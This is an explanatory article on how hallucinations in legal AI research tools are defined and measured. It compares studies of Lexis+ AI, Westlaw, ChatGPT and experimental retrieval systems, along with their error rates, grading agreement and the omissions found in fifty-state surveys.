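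A citation has a **mismatched case name** when it pairs the name of one case with the number of another. A Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. Anyone who looks up the number will see the problem at once, but a search for the name alone could miss it.

A **wrong page number** is tedious to catch and sometimes impossible without a subscription, because free copies of opinions often lack the official page breaks. The AI checkers in the study did worst on this type of error. The study's example from a real court is weak because the lawyer gave no page number.

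An **altered quotation** is easy to find by searching the full text of the opinion. In a Colorado case, a plaintiff attributed words to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chambers v. NASCO* that do not appear in it. Small differences are sometimes disputed. For example, the researchers did not penalize a checker for either flagging or ignoring "fact checking" in place of "factchecking".

**Misrepresented content** takes the most legal skill to detect. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show exactly what the defamatory statement was. The opinion contains no such rule, but confirming that requires reading and understanding it. Another example is Westlaw's description of *Robers*, which gave the opposite of the actual holding.

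The effort needed to find an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Liu and colleagues altered quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, which left the meaning intact, whereas a misrepresented holding can change who wins the case. Errors of these types also don't prove that a machine wrote the brief. In briefs filed before 2022, their AI checker found more than ten human mistakes, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers added them to the list of errors the checker was supposed to find.

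Liu and colleagues counted only the first two types when they measured how often ChatGPT models invent citations, and they describe the result as a lower bound. The Wilgarten answer would not be included in that count, and under the full scheme it would be an error only as misrepresented content. Lexis+ AI's answer about the undue-burden standard could pass all five checks because the scheme has no category for law that is no longer in force.

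### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a definition that would cover such cases. They argue that a legal hallucination is a failure of "legal warrant", meaning that the answer makes a claim that matters without authority that entitles it to do so. A claim matters if its being true or false could change what the user does. The authority has to meet these conditions:

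- It exists and supports the claim.
- It applies in the user's jurisdiction and forum, meaning the particular court or agency that will decide the matter.
- It fits the procedural posture, which is the stage the case has reached and what the parties are asking the court to do.
- It is in force on the relevant date.
- It has the status that the answer gives it, for example as binding law rather than a dissent.

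They express warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, so the same claim with the same source can be warranted for one person and unwarranted for another whose legal context differs.

In the main example, a person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026. The tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. The answer would have been right if the opponent had been a private company, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer in mid-June might give up with two weeks left to appeal.

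A citation check, which confirms that the source is real and on topic, would miss this error. Magesh and colleagues' scheme would catch it, because "yes, 30 days" is false for this person. Their "misgrounded" label also covers overruled cases and law from the wrong jurisdiction, so requiring legal warrant adds less to their scheme than to a citation check.

Taranukhin and Shwartz would have graders decide separately whether the tool should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for a missing fact, issued a warning, corrected the user or declined. This adds most where an answer is true but inadequate. Suppose the tool had said only that the deadline in an ordinary federal civil case is 30 days. That is true, so a grader using the older scheme could mark it partly correct, which counts as correct, and accept the citation as well, though a stricter grader might call the rule inapplicable.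 By Taranukhin and Shwartz's standard, refusing to discuss the veterans' case also fails, because the rules supply a clear answer. The Wilgarten reply fails because it should have corrected the user.

They would also weight claims by the harm an error could do:

weighted error = total weight of the unsupported claims / total weight of all the claims

Suppose a background statement has a weight of 1 and a deadline has a weight of 5. An answer with four correct background statements and a wrong deadline has a weighted error of 5/9, or 56%. If the deadline is right and one background statement is wrong, the weighted error is 1/9, or 11%. Without weights, both answers have an error rate of 20%. Weighting partly addresses Dahn's complaint that a single error rate lumps trivial mistakes together with serious ones, although people still have to agree on the weights.

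### Whether graders would agree

Nobody has yet shown that graders can apply the warrant test consistently. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried it on six questions, writing three answers to each themselves. All 18 passed on the existence and relevance of their sources, but only seven responded to the user properly, according to the published labels. The researchers wrote the answers to display these faults, so the gap shows, as they acknowledge, that the labels measure different things. It doesn't show how often real products fail. The labels also need tightening, because two of the flawed answers, one about Justice Ginsburg's vote on same-sex marriage and one about a housing deadline, cite no source and still pass on "source existence".

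Simpler schemes have done fairly well. Magesh and colleagues gave a fourth grader their written rules and 48 answers, without showing the earlier grades. The new grades matched on 41 of them, or 85.4%. Graders would sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. Liu and colleagues had a second expert review 40 of their labels for misrepresented content, and the expert agreed with 95% of them. That task was probably easier, because many of the errors were created by deliberately changing what a brief said about a case.

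Warrant graders would have more to disagree about. They first decide which statements in an answer matter, and two people may divide the same paragraph into different numbers of claims. They then choose among seven labels for how well the source supports each claim, including "partial", "inferential" and "unsettled". Taranukhin and Shwartz expect graders to agree well on whether a source exists, but less well on inference, procedural posture and how later courts have treated a case. They want agreement reported separately for each of these. They would also give a tool credit for saying the law is unsettled when it is.

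They also estimate that a 250-question test would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, or more if the questions are hard. They propose starting by putting 20 to 50 questions to several real products and having two people grade each answer. They accept that the case for the extra effort would be weaker if the new grades rarely changed which product did best or what seemed to be wrong with it.

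## Measured error rates in legal research tools

The best-known error rates for legal AI products come from a test that Magesh and colleagues ran in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of their questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters disputed the results, and both have since replaced the products. Other researchers later tested smaller companies' tools, law students working with AI, experimental systems and chatbots with no legal database, and counted errors in different ways.

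### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues took 40 of their 202 questions word for word from a bar exam course and a public collection of legal test questions. They wrote or adapted the other 162. The questions fall into four groups:

| Group | Questions | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Has a state court decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if it gave reasons but did not mention federal law? |
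| Specific to a jurisdiction or date | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels can be charged with theft? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser v. Cynosure*? |

On March 22, 2024, the researchers preregistered the study, publishing the questions and method before running it so that they could not choose questions based on which ones the products got wrong. Over the next month they pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and they tested Westlaw's tool between May 23 and 27. For comparison, they gave the same questions to an April 2024 version of GPT-4 that had no legal database to search, and told it to cite cases and hedge only when necessary. They graded all the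 answers by hand, with substantial agreement between graders (a kappa of 0.77).

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, meaning that the answer was correct and its sources supported it. Another 18% of its answers were incomplete, and 17% were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool answered about 42% accurately, gave incomplete answers to 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, like Lexis+ AI, hallucinated on about one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% and accurate ones to only 19%, largely because it could search Thomson Reuters' practice articles but not cases or statutes.

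Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth of its complete answers, and the two Thomson Reuters products each hallucinated in nearly half of theirs. Across all answers, including incomplete ones, all three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But the Thomson Reuters products' complete answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points on either side of Lexis's 17%, and six or seven on either side of Westlaw's 33%. The gap between the two products is too wide to be due to chance. Results for each group of questions are less certain, especially for the 22 false-premise questions, on which the products were most accurate. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular jurisdiction or date, but they were also frequent on general research questions.

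Both main products could also answer difficult questions well. One question was whether a six-year time limit applies when a worker sues over being fired for exposing fraud against the government. It came from a Supreme Court case about an ambiguous statute that Congress later rewrote. Lexis+ AI's answer identified the question's mistaken premise and cited the new text.

Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and because they wanted to test the publishers' claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucinations. They do not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use, and only the publishers know what their customers ask. The study is therefore strong evidence that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how many of a particular lawyer's questions the tools would have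 answered wrongly. The products were also changing at the time, and the researchers noticed that answers, particularly from Lexis+ AI, shifted during the study.

### The publishers' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI, which searched the law itself, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles about the law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had also quoted Thomson Reuters' "nearly zero" claim, although the executive who made it was talking about the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, a question Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong. The Westlaw tool correctly replied that she had not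 dissented.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the study's authors, told LawNext that the researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool without getting it. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research it was never intended to do, though Magesh and colleagues note that the company markets the underlying database for general legal research. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the tool it called "the right tool for this work".

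The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but adding the Westlaw tool did not improve Thomson Reuters' position much. The tool gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI. LawNext made the hallucination finding its headline in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". He gave no figure in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, an article in Law360, which LexisNexis owns, or in his longer statement to LawNext. He also said an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. The researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI on April 22, so their results can't confirm or refute that claim.

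In June 2024 Dahn replied in a Thomson Reuters post that internal tests of the Westlaw tool showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with the study's figure of 42%. Dahn said the company had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. He suggested that the researchers had found more errors because they asked kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

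The two figures are somewhat closer than they look, because the study's 42% leaves out refusals and correct answers that cited nothing, some of which a company might reasonably count as accurate. But even if all of these incomplete answers counted, Westlaw's total would be only 67%. The choice of questions may explain some of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it, because the tool also hallucinated often on general research questions, and few of its errors came from the more unusual questions on citation format. Dahn's post describes the grading procedure but does not include the questions, answers or grading rules, so nobody outside the company can check the 90%.

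### The products on sale now

Nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for CoCounsel Legal or Lexis+ with Protégé on legal research, and articles about them still repeat the figures from 2024. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, included an earlier CoCounsel in a February 2025 report. According to LawNext, that report covered tasks such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them, and left legal research for later.

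Some evidence suggests that errors still get through. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The lawyer seems to have used the tool after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* One brief cannot show how common such errors are.

The current error rates are hard even to guess. Language models have improved a great deal, which should have reduced the reading errors that were Westlaw's main weakness in 2024. But Deep Research writes whole reports instead of the few paragraphs the old tool produced, and longer answers can contain more errors.

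### A comparison with lawyers

A 17% error rate would be easier to judge alongside the error rate of lawyers using an ordinary database. Magesh and colleagues did not measure this, but Vals AI's October 2025 report, *VLAIR*, did. It compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three products from smaller legal companies: Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack.

Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions with model answers. Vals AI dropped one because of a mistake in its wording. It collected the products' answers in the first three weeks of July 2025, using the version of ChatGPT sold to teams, which could search the web. The lawyers came from a US firm, had two weeks, and could use any research tool without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The overall score was a weighted average:

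score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Accuracy means that the answer is correct and contains no errors. Authoritativeness depends on whether it cites relevant and valid sources, and appropriateness on whether a lawyer could send it to a colleague or client without changes. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LawNext reported that all four products came within a point or two of 80% for accuracy alone, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The products differed mainly in their sources. ChatGPT scored 70% for authoritativeness and the legal products averaged 76%, which gave them a lead of 2.4 points in the overall score.

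Graders could give partial marks and could mark down a true answer for leaving out part of the model answer, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the answers were hallucinated. Marking down omissions hurt the lawyers in particular, because they wrote shorter answers. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks many of their low marks went to answers that were correct but brief. The report therefore shows that the AI products gave fuller answers to these questions, but not whether they made fewer false statements than the lawyers.

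The test was also easier than ordinary research in one respect, because Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, and these tools sometimes fail by choosing the wrong one. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. The test was harder in other respects, since the products had to answer without follow-up questions and could not use their special workflows.

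The products sometimes failed to answer. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned nothing four times and Midpage three times. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often then answered from memory and received partial marks. Graders in the Magesh study would have counted such an answer as incomplete if it was correct but cited nothing, and as hallucinated if it contained a mistake.

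Vals AI disclosed that at least one of the tested companies is its customer. It also let companies withdraw before publication, and vLex withdrew Vincent AI. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never joined. The results therefore come only from companies willing to have them published.

### Law students working with AI

Lawyers may catch some of an AI tool's errors and add others, so the number of errors in their finished work can differ from the number in the tool's answers. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) examined finished work in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial first released in 2025. They gave 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments that a junior lawyer might receive, such as writing a persuasive letter, analyzing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two with the 2024 version of Vincent AI, two with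 OpenAI's o1-preview and two without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomly chose which tool a student used for which assignment. Vincent could search a legal database, and o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before writing an answer.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that researchers found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. If every student finished every assignment, that is about one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent and one per 23 with o1-preview. The counts are so small that a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time even if the two tools were equally prone to error.

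vLex, the maker of Vincent, announced in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its product had hallucinated less than students working without AI. In the published article, the researchers say only that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations". This is still a good result, because it suggests that students using a retrieval tool can work faster without making up more law, at least on assignments like these.

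On four of the six assignments, o1-preview raised the overall quality of students' work by about 10% to 28%, and Vincent raised it by 8% to 15%. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. The clearest gain in accuracy came when students used o1-preview to analyze a single document they had been given, which required little research. A supervising lawyer who judges memos by how well they read could therefore trust AI-assisted ones too much.

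The published article also reports that the students' productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to the tools. Both tools date from 2024, and practicing lawyers might use them differently from students.

### How errors per claim become errors per answer

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers that contained at least one hallucinated claim. If one claim in a twenty-claim answer is hallucinated, the first rate is 5% for that answer, but the second counts the whole answer as hallucinated. The study tested eight experimental systems, each combining BM25 word search or a vector search called E5 with one of four language models (Llama 3.1 8B,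 Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5). The researchers used 149 questions in English about European data protection law and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into individual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

If each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the share of answers with at least one error is:

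share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of claims in an answer. On data protection law, GPT-5 with BM25 got 1.5% of its claims wrong and made an average of 17.9 claims per answer. The chance that all of them are right is 0.985^17.9, or 76%, so the formula predicts errors in about 24% of answers. Errors actually appeared in 30 of 149 answers, or 20.1%.

The prediction is too high mainly because errors cluster. Of the 30 faulty answers, 15 contained one wrong claim and 15 contained two to five. When several errors fall in the same answer, fewer answers contain any. The formula also uses the average number of claims for every answer, which raises the prediction a little. On the civil code, where the same system made only 7.5 claims per answer and got 1.2% of them wrong, the formula predicts errors in 8.7% of answers, and the researchers observed them in 8.3%.

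A system can make fewer errors per claim without giving the user fewer faulty answers. Mixtral with vector search got 4.7% of its claims about data protection wrong, three times the rate of GPT-5 with BM25. But it made only six claims per answer, and 21.5% of its answers contained an error, almost the same share as GPT-5's 20.1%. A lawyer who wanted one point of law might prefer Mixtral's short answers, but for a broad overview, GPT-5 would supply far more correct information per error.

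Length may also explain part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis in 2024. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and Magesh and colleagues suggested that the longer answers had more chances to include an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. On this rough estimate, length accounts for a little over half of the gap.

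Across the eight systems, the share of answers with an error ranged from 8.3%, for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, to 48.3%, for Llama with vector search on data protection law. Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. The Llama systems again made the most errors, which broadly supports the paper's conclusion that the earlier pattern held. But a good score on one set of questions did not guarantee a good score on another set about the same law. GPT-5 with BM25, previously the best system on the civil code, now made errors in 33.8% of its answers on that code, the same share as Llama with vector search, while GPT-4 with vector search made errors in only 8.5%.

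Many of the new questions also had false premises, which the systems often accepted. For example, one question from the original set asks how European data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the law does not require. On the new false-premise questions, GPT-5 made errors in 23% to 39% of its answers, depending on the search method and the body of law. The commercial products that Magesh and colleagues tested had been most accurate on questions of this kind, so the relative difficulty of question types varies between systems.

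The study's results call for caution because the researchers relied on automatic labels for the claims and left expert review of those labels for future work. They also report a "strict" rate that counts only contradicted claims. This rate should never be higher than the ordinary rate, which includes those claims too. Yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate per answer is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%. The two rates must use different comparisons, so the strict rate does not show what share of the ordinary errors were serious.

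### Chatbots without a legal database

Many people ask a general chatbot about the law, and it may answer from its training alone. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive ChatGPT models to write legal documents of the kind that had got people into trouble in court. Each model had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. In response to 92 prompts, the models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only invented and misnamed cases as hallucinated.

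The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024, the rate had fallen to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, an increase too large to be explained by chance. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there was more to check. Liu and colleagues note that models after GPT-3.5 cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. But obscurity alone cannot explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because the GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases and had the lowest error rates.

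*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer and older models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models could not search the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the 305 multiple-choice questions, answering 90.5% correctly. The researchers also checked 5,140 citations in the models' written answers to 350 other questions to see whether each cited norm (a legal rule or ruling with an identifying number) existed and supported the claim.

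Across all models, 53.2% of the citations were correct. Another 45.2% were to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% were to a norm that did not exist. A test for invented law alone would have missed more than 95% of the bad citations. Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 cited the right norm 90.3% of the time, while Nemotron 49B, an open model from Nvidia, did so 23.1% of the time.

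GPT-5.4 graded these citations and was also one of the models tested. Because this could make its grades unreliable, a team of legal experts checked a sample without seeing them. The experts and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether an answer contained a bad citation 91% of the time. In every disagreement, GPT-5.4 had missed a bad citation that the experts found, so the true share of bad citations may be somewhat higher. The experts' scores also showed that GPT-5.4 graded its own answers more harshly than those of most other models.

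Manrique and colleagues found that the models did worst when they had to recall an exact fact. Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for the name of the judge behind a ruling or the number of an article in a statute. Some of these rulings were very recent, and a model's training data cannot include decisions made after its training ended. A tool that could look up the rulings would probably do much better.

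An answer's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was correct. An automatic grader scored how directly each answer addressed the question, and this score was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Asking several models did not solve the problem either. On the multiple-choice questions, models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

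These are the most recent models in any of the studies. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026.

### Why the rates cannot form one ranking

The rates for GPT-5.1 (6.57%) and Lexis+ AI (17%) don't show which is safer, because they measure different things. GPT-5.1's rate is the share of citations that were to invented or misnamed cases, while Lexis+ AI's is the share of whole answers that contained any false statement about the law. If GPT-5.1 wrote a brief with ten citations and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one hallucinated citation would be 1 − 0.9343^10, or 49%. That figure excludes real cases that it described wrongly.

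| Study | What it tested | What the rate is a share of | What lowers the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal products, spring 2024 | Questions asked | Any false statement, or a source that does not support the answer |
| Vals AI | Three legal products and ChatGPT, July 2025 | Marks available | Errors, omissions, weak sources, poor presentation |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Students using two AI tools from 2024 | No rate, only a count | Hallucinations left in the finished work |
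| Das and colleagues | Eight experimental systems, models up to GPT-5 | Claims, or answers | Claims that the evidence does not support |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT models, late 2023 to late 2025 | Case citations | Invented or misnamed cases |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 general models, up to GPT-5.4 | Citations to numbered norms | Norms that are invented or do not support the claim |

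A broader definition of error can produce a much higher rate. When New Jersey's public defenders put 100 of their own questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents, 66% of the answers had problems. Stammbach and colleagues counted answers that were incomplete, wordy or off the point, as well as hallucinations. The office reasonably used the figure to decide that the tool was not reliable enough for its work. But because the figure covers more than hallucinations, it does not mean that NotebookLM hallucinated four times as often as Lexis+ AI.

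A system's error rate depends on which errors are counted and which questions are asked. In the Luxembourg study, GPT-5 with BM25 has an error rate of 0.9% when counting only contradicted claims about data protection law. The rate is 20.1% when counting all answers with an unsupported claim, and 33.8% for the expert's new questions about the civil code. A company could quote the first figure and a critic the last, and both would be accurate.

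Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because the products face the same questions and grading rules. Such comparisons show that Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than Westlaw's tool in the spring of 2024, and that ChatGPT matched three legal products for accuracy in July 2025 but cited weaker sources. A law firm choosing between current products would learn more by giving each one the same questions from its recent work and having lawyers who already know the answers grade the results.

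## What the tools leave out

The error rates above cover false statements and bad citations, but an answer can also mislead through what it leaves out. Suppose the Ohio debtor's lawyer reads in an AI tool's answer that some courts have treated the bankruptcy deadline as jurisdictional, with accurate quotations from two 1990s decisions and links to both. Every statement is true and every citation supports it, but the lawyer will still lose because the answer leaves out that the Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Kontrick*.

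Selective retrieval means returning some of the relevant sources and leaving out others without telling the user. The missing item may be a contrary case, an exception to a rule or, in a survey of state laws, a whole state. Omissions are harder for a lawyer to catch than wrong citations because there is no citation to look up. Graders can also overlook them, and Magesh and colleagues' scheme did not penalize omissions. Taranukhin and Shwartz want graders to examine the authority a tool omitted as well as what it cited.

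### Precision and recall

Precision and recall distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. Precision is the share of a system's results that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant material that it finds.

A question about unemployment benefits shows the difference. A worker who loses a job usually qualifies based on wages earned in a "base period", typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. Someone who started work recently may have earned too little in that period, so many states offer an alternative base period, most often the last four quarters. The US Department of Labor lists 38 states that offer one. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested whether survey tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw and a research system called STARA could identify these states.

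| Tool | States listed | Of these, on the official list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 19 | 15 | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| Westlaw | 49 | 37 | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| STARA | 37 | 35 | 95% | 92% | 93% |

For Lexis, precision is 15/19 and recall is 15/38. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. The ordinary average of Lexis's precision and recall is 59%, but its F1 score is 53%.

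Westlaw's score makes its tool look more reliable than it is. The tool identified almost every state as having an alternative base period, and most states do have one. The same tendency to include too many states hurt its accuracy much more on a rarer provision. When the researchers asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, the tool's answer included 21 states that were not on the official list, and 20 of those were wrong.

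### Fifty states at once

Lawyers often need to know how a rule varies across the country, for example when a client employs people in 30 states. A careful survey can take months. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both advertise AI surveys that take minutes.

The base-period question comes from LaborBench, a test that Hariri and Ho (2025) built from the Labor Department's survey of state unemployment laws and describe in *AI for Statutory Simplification*. A team of the department's lawyers spends about six months on each edition of the survey, which compares the laws in about 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the tables into questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute.

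Researchers first tested five inexpensive language models from 2024 on LaborBench's yes-or-no questions. Letting the models search the states' unemployment laws raised average recall from 52% to 81%, but precision only from 45% to 57%. Searching therefore helped the models find provisions more than it helped them read the provisions correctly. For example, Colorado's definition of an employer closely follows the federal one, which covers anyone who employs a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. Google's Gemini wrongly reported different thresholds, 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal statute.

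Afane and colleagues then tested the commercial products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types. They used only Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the fifty-state survey in Lexis+ AI's Protégé, so the results don't cover ordinary case research.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
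| Hariri and Ho's systems with search, average | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |

The two products have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. Suppose 20 of the 50 states have a certain law. At these rates, Westlaw's tool would list about 36 states, half of them wrongly, and miss two. Lexis's would list eight or nine, get about six right and miss 14. A lawyer who checked every entry on Westlaw's list would have a lot to read but would find most of the errors. A lawyer who did the same with Lexis's list would remove the two or three mistakes but still not know about the 14 missing states.

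Westlaw's wrong answers could also take a long time to check. One answer was that Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and it cited four provisions. They concern child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits and the food stamp program's own collections, and none allows the deduction. An answer on Tennessee described voluntary payments that employers could make to lower their tax rate, with a 120-day deadline. The statute it cited mentions neither the payments nor the deadline.

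Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage in this test because it accepts only 300 characters per question, while Lexis accepts 5,000. For a question about farm workers, STARA and Lexis received more than 1,500 characters of background on what counts as a farm and which differences from federal law matter. Westlaw received a two-line summary. The researchers could not fit some complex questions into the limit at all. They say they otherwise kept the questions identical, but in one example in the paper's appendix, Westlaw received a different question from the other two. Customers face the same limit, so it is a defect in the product, but it also means the 58% does not measure only how well the tool reads statutes.

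The researchers also have an interest in the result, since Ho helped develop the winning tool, STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), and he and Hariri created LaborBench. STARA attaches to each provision the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it, then has a language model judge every provision that passes a keyword filter, rather than retrieving only the best few passages. A fifty-state question takes about 50 minutes, even with several states running at once. The researchers wrote the filters to suit the test questions, whereas the commercial tools searched much more widely and often cited laws on other subjects.

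Only Lexis's tool seems to have had a lower F1 score than a system that answered yes to every question, although according to the paper both commercial tools did. The paper gives the always-yes score as 73% in the text and 67% in a table, which would require yes to be the right answer to 57% or 50% of the questions. Its other figures imply a lower share. Westlaw's tool gave 596 wrong yes answers with a precision of 50%, so it also gave about 596 right ones. Those were 91% of all the true yes answers, so yes was the right answer to about 655 of the 1,647 questions, or 40%. The same calculation for Lexis gives about 45%. An always-yes system would then have an F1 score of 57% to 62%, slightly below Westlaw's 64%. An always-no system would find no laws but would be accurate 55% to 60% of the time, about as often as Westlaw's tool.

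### The omissions in the official tables

When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 yes answers that appeared wrong against the statutes, they found that 135 were right and that the Labor Department's lawyers had missed the provisions. After correction, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%, its precision to 94% and its recall to 89%.

Many of the gaps concern when a state will let people keep benefits it overpaid. For California, the tables correctly list financial hardship but give no other grounds. The statute also protects people who received the money through no fault of their own, if taking it back would be unfair, and allows a waiver when an employer pressured the worker into the overpayment. A worker with some savings who relied on the table might repay money that the state would have let them keep.

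People miss such provisions for some of the same reasons software does. States describe the same idea in different words, and the important phrase may be in a definition or a cross-reference. STARA found nine omissions in 31 questions about Michigan, but none for Arizona or Kentucky.

The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, because Westlaw's 596 apparent errors were too many to check by hand. The correction probably would not have helped those tools much. On three questions where the researchers checked all three tools, STARA had found seven provisions missing from the official tables, of which Westlaw's tool had found five and Lexis's three. If those proportions held for all 135, Westlaw's accuracy would rise to about 62% and Lexis's would fall to about 63%, because each provision a tool missed would count against it. Seven provisions are a very small sample,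 but nothing in it suggests that either product would come close to 92%.

STARA's corrected figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers reviewed only the answers on which STARA and the tables disagreed, so if both had missed a law, STARA's "no" would still count as correct. STARA also missed 69 provisions that were in the tables. Of these, 24 came from two questions, where the keyword filter had probably removed laws with unusual wording. STARA also searched only statutes, so it could not find rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that exist only in regulations or agency policy.

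### When a failed search becomes an answer

When a legal research tool finds nothing, it can report that it found nothing or that no such law exists. Hariri and Ho instructed their models to name the most relevant of the retrieved provisions and to answer no if none seemed relevant, so the models reported a failed search as the absence of a law. They found nothing relevant almost a fifth of the time. In those cases recall was only 12%, so when the true answer was yes, the models answered no 88% of the time.

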